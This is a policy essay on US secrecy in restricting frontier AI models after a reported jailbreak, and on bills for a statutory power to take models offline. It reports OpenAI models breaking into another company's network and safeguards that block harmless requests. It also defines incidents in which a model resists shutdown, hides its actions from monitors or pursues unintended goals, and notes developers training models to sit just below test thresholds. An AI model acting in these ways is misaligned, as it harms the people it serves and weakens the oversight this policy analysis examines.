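On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick and the White House chief of staff. They made nine requests and asked for an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). They asked what standards and legal authorities apply to restricting a model, which officials decide, and how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal. They also asked whether outside experts could take part in testing, how the government would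 avoid cutting off allies, and whether its actions were pushing customers towards Chinese models.

In their seventh request, they asked what authority officials rely on when they informally press a developer to change a model, especially under threat of an export control, and how they record such instructions. A written record would give later FOIA requesters or congressional investigators something to find. One signatory, Mark Warner, was the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee and used to handling classified information. The administration does not seem to have published a response to this letter either.

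On 9 September, a coalition of 28 organisations, ranging from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to President Trump about the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of it, but said the government had an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress needed the framework because it was writing its own AI legislation. Seven weeks later, the government refused to give the group Protect Democracy any of the text.

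### Secret law

Legal scholars have long argued about rules that the public can't read. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller describes an imaginary king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, one of which is keeping the rules from the people who are supposed to obey them. Fuller accepts that few citizens read statutes. He thinks governments should publish them anyway because many people follow the example of the few who read them, the public can criticise bad laws, and officials can otherwise ignore their own rules unnoticed.

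The June order meets Fuller's requirement only in the narrowest sense, in that Anthropic received the letter it had to obey. It does not serve his other purposes, because customers could not criticise the terms until Bloomberg printed them, and other developers still can't tell whether Commerce would apply the same reasoning to them.

Later writers distinguish secret law from secret facts. In *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016), Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice accepts that governments must keep some facts secret but would set a higher standard for withholding law. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor, proposes in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) that the government announce whenever it creates secret law and give that law an expiry date. He would ban secret criminal law. Lutnick threatened a company with criminal penalties in an unpublished letter, although the company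 had a copy.

The best-known example is the US government's bulk collection of telephone records. The Patriot Act let the government obtain records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government secretly interpreted this to cover the records of nearly everyone's calls, and a surveillance court approved. Anyone could read the statute, but few people knew of the interpretation until Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the interpretation and Congress ended the bulk collection.

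Lutnick's letter orders one company, Anthropic, to stop serving foreigners. It also treats remote use of a model as an export, an interpretation that could apply to every American developer. The case for publishing that interpretation is much stronger than the case for publishing the order.

### What secrecy costs

Companies can't obey rules they have no way of knowing. On 11 June, a lawyer advising Anthropic could have read every published regulation without finding a requirement to check the nationality of Fable's users. BIS's website still carried advice suggesting that no such check was required. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the path in the executive order. But a developer that was not invited to the August meetings can't read the document that describes that path.

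Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether the government treats rivals equally. The R Street Institute objects that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed online despite having the same weakness. Officials may have restricted only Anthropic's models because they thought them more capable or, as some people speculated, because they were already in a dispute with the company over military contracts. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, the remedy and whether other models had the same weakness. Commerce has published no such guidance, so outsiders can't rule out either explanation.

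Outsiders can't test the evidence either. When members asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's testing unit. Anthropic says CAISI thought highly of Fable's safeguards. Publishing even a summary of the government's evaluation would show whether it supported the order. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Distrust of a company is a different reason from the one Lutnick gave in his letter, which was the risk of foreign military use.

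The choice of trusted partners leaves room for favouritism. A security company not on Lutnick's list of 26 June could not find out why, while a competitor on the list could offer clients a better tool. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that some AI developers have made sizable donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. It also cites reports that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, helped persuade Trump to delay the executive order in May. None of this shows that anyone bought a place on a list. Disclosure can make outside checks possible. After the House committee released the chip export licences, for example, anyone could compare the approved Chinese buyers with the Defense Department's list of alleged military companies.

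Uncertainty about restrictions harms customers and allies even when no restriction is in force. The five senators warned that customers and allies would "plan around that uncertainty", for example by keeping American models out of important work. A hospital may pay for a second supplier it never uses because it can't judge how likely another shutdown is, and allied governments can't judge this either. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that those outside the process would be left guessing how the administration meant to carry out its policy.

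The senators' evidence of damage is mixed. They wrote that a blacklisted Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown, but they did not show that the shutdown caused the rise. They also pointed out that when OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. They suggested that an opaque process was making American labs too cautious. That is plausible for Anthropic, whose new safeguards block more harmless requests, but a model might refuse to analyse an attack for other reasons.

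### The case for secrecy

Publishing a working jailbreak shows every attacker how to use it. Software flaws pose the same problem, so many security researchers keep them private for a fixed period, often 90 days, to give the maker time to fix them. Governments have at least as good a reason to wait. If Amazon's technique had given users access to all of Mythos's hacking abilities, as officials feared, publishing the evidence on 12 June would have caused the harm that the order was meant to prevent. If the technique also worked on other companies' models, publication would have been dangerous even after Anthropic switched off its own.

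A capability threshold can be sensitive too. If developers know the exact test, they can train a model to score just below the limit without making it any safer. The test questions may also reveal unpatched flaws in real software, or show a foreign government what kinds of attacks the National Security Agency (NSA) can detect. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, would avoid these problems, but computing power is a cruder measure of what a model can do.

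Intelligence is often the hardest evidence to disclose. Suppose the White House did learn that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Publishing the proof might reveal which of the group's accounts or computers the US government was watching. The group would then switch to others, and the government would lose its best way of knowing whether the restriction had worked.

Emergencies also leave little time for notice. If Commerce had announced on a Monday that it would restrict Fable on Friday, anyone planning an attack would have had four days to use the model as much as possible. Buyers similarly stockpile chips when they expect a ban. A private letter can take effect before attackers or buyers react.

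Companies need protection as well. A competitor can learn from a licence application who is buying, how much and for what purpose. If applications were public, exporters would have a reason to tell BIS as little as possible. Anyone who wants to steal access to a hacking model could use a list of organisations with early access to choose targets. If the government published every suspicion about a model, it could ruin a small developer over a fault that turned out not to exist.

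These reasons for secrecy are serious, and the people demanding disclosure mostly accept them. The House members offered to meet in a classified setting, the senators allowed for a classified annex, and the coalition accepted that some passages might have to stay private.

### Which of the six points each reason covers

Each reason for secrecy protects particular information, often for a limited time:

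| Point of disclosure | Best reason to withhold it | How far the reason goes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A warning would let buyers or attackers act first | Until the restriction takes effect, or longer if it targets one buyer under investigation |
| Text | It may contain intelligence or company data | Those passages only |
| Legal authority | The provision cited might hint at a secret concern | Rarely far, because the laws themselves are public |
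| Criteria | Developers could train a model to pass the test | Test questions and perhaps exact scores, but not who decides or how to appeal |
| Factual grounds | They may reveal a working attack or an intelligence source | An attack until it is fixed; a source for much longer |
| Exempted parties | Names identify targets and a company's customers | Names, but not the number of parties or how officials choose them |

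Of the reasons for secrecy, the need for speed justifies the least. It explains why Commerce gave Anthropic no warning, but Commerce could have posted the letter on its website as soon as Anthropic received it. BIS also showed in November that it can publish a rule and bring it into force without first taking comments.

Hiding the legal authority is hard to justify. Naming a provision could sometimes reveal a secret, as it might have with the telephone records, where explaining the government's interpretation would have exposed the programme. Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence revealed much less, because the regulation covers about a dozen countries and does not describe what any of them did. Bloomberg's publication of the letter is a partial test of whether disclosure causes harm. Officials do not seem to have identified any, and Commerce lifted the controls two weeks later.

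The case for keeping the criteria secret depends on who already knows them. The government may share the classified threshold with developers where appropriate, and developers are best placed to train a model to evade it. Withholding the threshold from everyone else still keeps it from foreign attackers, but it does less to prevent cheating and leaves small companies guessing what the threshold is. The government could keep its test questions secret and publish a general description of what the tests measure, as examiners do. It could also publish deadlines and the appeal process, because neither reveals how to attack a bank.

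Secrecy about the factual grounds is the easiest to defend, at least at first. But by 30 June Anthropic had publicly described Amazon's findings and trained a classifier to block the technique. Any remaining reason to withhold the government's evaluation must therefore concern intelligence sources, confidential company data or similar weaknesses in other models. Officials could give this material to the Banking and Foreign Affairs committees without publishing it.

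Those committees can also get the names of trusted partners if Commerce obtained them under the export regulations, as it presumably did for the list of 26 June. It is less clear whether ECRA gives Congress access to the names in the White House's messages to AI labs, because the administration treats early access as part of a voluntary framework outside export law. Congress.wiki (2026) describes a bill by Representative Michael McCaul that would require BIS to publish "is informed" letters, but the White House messages are not export control letters.

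## Proposals for a statutory power to restrict models

Three proposals from 2026 would settle when the government may take a model offline. Publishing "is informed" letters would only show developers how Commerce uses its export powers. The proposals apply directly to a developer's release or use of a model, so the government would not have to argue that a chat with Fable is an export.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day. The *FRONTIER Act* then went to two House committees (LegiScan, 2026). Neither bill seems to have reached a vote by early December, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

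The third proposal is a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices before Politico published it on 16 October. Critics called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FRONTIER Act came out of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

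Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have been negotiating another bill. It would include a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In September Semafor called the bill the only viable option before 2027, but at that point the senators had not released the text. According to the investor news feed Newsquawk, Punchbowl later reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold.

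| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who restricts the model | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Required finding | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A serious incident has already occurred | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act |
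| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit | No fixed limit in published accounts |
| Disclosure | Every order to Congress within three days; final orders to the public, with redactions | Notice to users; a report to Congress, with no deadline | Evaluators warn Commerce within 72 hours; court filings are normally public unless sealed |
| What a court decides | Whether a final order is arbitrary or unlawful | Whether to uphold the order; the bill sets no standard | Whether to block the model at all |

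### Commerce acts first

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or means of access. The Secretary could therefore order a developer to block the use of a model for cybersecurity while allowing its other uses.

The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to wait. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the dangerous circumstances, state what would end the restriction and, if the developer could fix the problem, explain how. Published accounts of Lutnick's June letter mention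 neither a condition for ending the restriction nor a way to fix the problem.

The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary picks the hearing officer, so Commerce would review its own decision, as it does in export appeals. To keep the restriction beyond 45 days, the Secretary must issue a final order with written factual findings, and must make new findings for each renewal.

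Under this bill, until an order is final, courts could hear only claims that the statute, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A claim that officials restricted a model to punish its developer's opinions does not clearly qualify, although a similar claim helped Anthropic win in California. The June order lasted 18 days, so an order like it could end under this bill without a judge reviewing it. Once an order is final, the developer could challenge it as arbitrary or capricious, a challenge that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) does not allow.

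The bill sets a demanding standard for the required finding, and the June jailbreak might not have met it. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", and Anthropic's tests suggested that other public models offered the same help. However, a separate exclusion for public information covers only information available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The government could cite this limit to argue that information isn't public just because a rival chatbot provides it.

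The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to avoid the rule by giving another reason. For example, Commerce could argue that the risk cited in Lutnick's letter, diversion to foreign military intelligence, is a different ground. Restricting a model would then be easier under export law than under the law Congress wrote for the purpose.

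### Homeland Security acts after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the possibility that a company can't stop its own system. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu say no law guarantees that companies can. The bill would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from their most expensive models to maintain a way to shut those models down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, or a milder step in proportion to the incident.

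The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. A covered incident is one in which a model interferes with a shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitors, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct.

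This power doesn't cover events during structured testing. Amazon's researchers found the Fable jailbreak by testing the model, so Homeland Security probably could not have used the power in June. The July break-in to Hugging Face's systems by two OpenAI models is a closer fit, though OpenAI could argue that the models were still in a test.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its being issued, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

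### A court decides first

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argued that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Under its draft bill, a judge would exercise that authority. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case regardless of what an outside evaluator had found, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

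The judge would also have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model online. The test partly covers that harm, because Commerce would have to show an imminent catastrophe. But a judge could find the danger real and still refuse to block the model because too many businesses relied on it.

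It is unclear whether the draft would prevent another letter like the one in June. Stanciuc writes that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's federal affairs lead, that the draft does not replace export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, Commerce could avoid the judge by sending a letter.

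Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would override some state laws on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's provisions on state law.

### A flaw reported on a Friday

Suppose a security firm reports that users can get a popular model to write working attacks on the software that runs power grids. As far as anyone knows, no attacker has done so.

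Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that evening. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. The government would not have to announce the order, so the public would probably learn of it from the developer or from customers who noticed that the model had stopped working.

By Monday, the House and Senate Judiciary committees, Senate Commerce, and House Energy and Commerce would have a copy of the order and a statement of its preliminary basis. None of these committees oversees export controls. Members could tell the public anything unclassified they had learned, but the government would still not have to publish anything.

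During the first week, the developer could repair the flaw and apply to have the order lifted. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer. If the repair removed the danger, the Secretary would have to lift the order and publish the reasons, so the public could have an official explanation within about three weeks.

If the repair did not satisfy the Secretary, the order could still be in force after a month, unpublished and with the courts mostly unable to review it. To keep the restriction, the government would have to issue a final order by day 45 and publish its findings. If it let the provisional order lapse instead, it would never have to publish anything.

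Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could not order anything on Friday, because no incident would have occurred yet. If attackers used the model to cause $100 million in damage the following Wednesday, Homeland Security could probably order it offline that day, and the company would have to tell its users about the order as soon as practicable. The public would therefore learn of the restriction sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but might not learn the reasons for it.

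The company could petition Homeland Security by Friday, and if the department didn't answer within five days, the petition would count as refused. The company could be in court within the first month. But the model would stay offline until Homeland Security or the judges changed the order, and the department would have no deadline for reporting to Congress.

### A published control under existing law

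The Commerce Department could use the 0Y521 series, its temporary category of published export controls, without waiting for Congress. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add an item, with the agreement of the Defense and State departments, if the item offers a significant military or intelligence advantage or if there are foreign policy reasons to control it. An entry lasts a year. BIS can extend it twice, and can extend it further only if the head of the agency finds that doing so serves national security or foreign policy.

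In January 2020 BIS used the series for AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images, and required a licence for every destination except Canada. An entry for frontier models could set technical limits, such as a level of skill at exploiting software flaws. If BIS kept the exception for Canada, the developer in Toronto and a Canadian engineer in California could both keep using a listed model.

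An entry would also involve the departments that Commerce left out in June. But it would not settle the dispute over remote access, and a developer challenging the entry would face the same narrow court review as now.

### Remedies between inaction and shutdown

Officials also need something to do about a flaw that is real but doesn't justify a worldwide shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a scale of responses:

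- for a narrow jailbreak, a repair and monitoring;
- for a moderate increase in the risk of misuse, narrower access and more detailed logs;
- for a dangerous ability with safeguards that users can bypass, temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them;
- for an acute threat to national security, an emergency order and a classified review.

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an independent agency with the power to impose these remedies. The agency would have 72 hours to check a reported threat and impose a temporary measure, and 30 days to issue a written determination. Measures would lapse if the agency missed the deadlines.

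The government could use much of this scale without a new agency. Where BIS can lawfully require a licence, it can attach conditions, and it can agree on repairs with a developer before sending a letter. Lutnick's letter of 26 June was already an intermediate remedy, because it restored access to Mythos 5 only for approved users. A statute would add deadlines and make it harder for officials to go straight to the most severe step.

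Skeptics doubt that anyone can properly evaluate a frontier model in 72 hours. Rasser answers that the reviewers would only be checking one specific claim against results from their testing of the model before release. Doing that in 72 hours is realistic for a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported, if the agency has enough people, but CAISI, Commerce's testing unit, has only about 30 staff.

### Conditions on the power

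The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and that another administration might have acted as this one did in June. It wants Congress to require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps keep a power to override a restriction. These conditions would apply whatever law the government relied on, and would cover open-weight models.

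Disclosure and court review support each other. To challenge an order, a developer needs to know the grounds for it, and a court case can reveal facts that the government left out of its public notice. The FRONTIER Act provides for both, but mostly after the first 45 days.

A congressional override is harder to design because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its vote alone. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. A president who had just restricted a model would probably veto a bill to release it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. A more practical rule would end the restriction after a fixed period unless Congress voted to extend it. The Center for American Progress does not specify which kind of override it means.

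### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz argues that waiting for a court is too slow because some AI accidents can't be undone. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down before the dispute is settled. Cimino replies that Anthropic wants courts to act quickly, as they can for urgent workplace dangers, and that such a large power needs safeguards against abuse. Judges can issue a temporary order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, so speed may not be the main problem.

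Giving a judge enough proof may be harder than reaching one quickly. In June officials might have reached a judge on the night of the order, but the judge would probably have wanted more than the verbal evidence that Anthropic says it received. Congress could let an order take effect immediately and lapse after a week unless a judge confirmed it. This would answer Mowshowitz's objection without keeping a developer out of court for 45 days.

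Officials could also abuse a standing power. The Center for American Progress fears that they might secretly make a model's release conditional on changes to what it will say. Rasser replies that the present system is easier to abuse, since the June shutdown began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary. He would give the new agency's leaders fixed terms, require unclassified findings and fund the agency without industry fees.

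His reply is convincing for an agency like that, but the FRONTIER Act gives the power to a political appointee who can overrule the specialists. Even an order that lapsed after 45 days could ruin a product launch, although the bill prevents the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

Published thresholds may go out of date as developers learn to train capable models with less computing. The FRONTIER Act handles this badly, because the Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. The AI Kill Switch Act covers models whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, so a model could fall below the threshold as prices dropped. Homeland Security would have to update that definition every year, which should help. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) used a lower threshold of 10^25 operations and suggested that a capability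 test might eventually make sense. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU already lets officials designate smaller models directly.

The harm thresholds may also be too high. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on very large risks. A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, but the Secretary could not restrict the model without finding a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Cimino concedes that it is "probably time to re-evaluate" the similar thresholds in Anthropic's draft.

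Others may prefer to rely on voluntary testing. President Trump still opposed AI regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Rasser reports that CAISI has conducted more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five leading developers. Cooperation also led to a better safeguard for Fable within 18 days, although Anthropic was under an order at the time.

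Anthropic and the government tested Fable together but had no agreed procedure when Amazon reported the jailbreak. A statute could keep the voluntary tests and add rules for what happens when a developer and the government disagree about the results.
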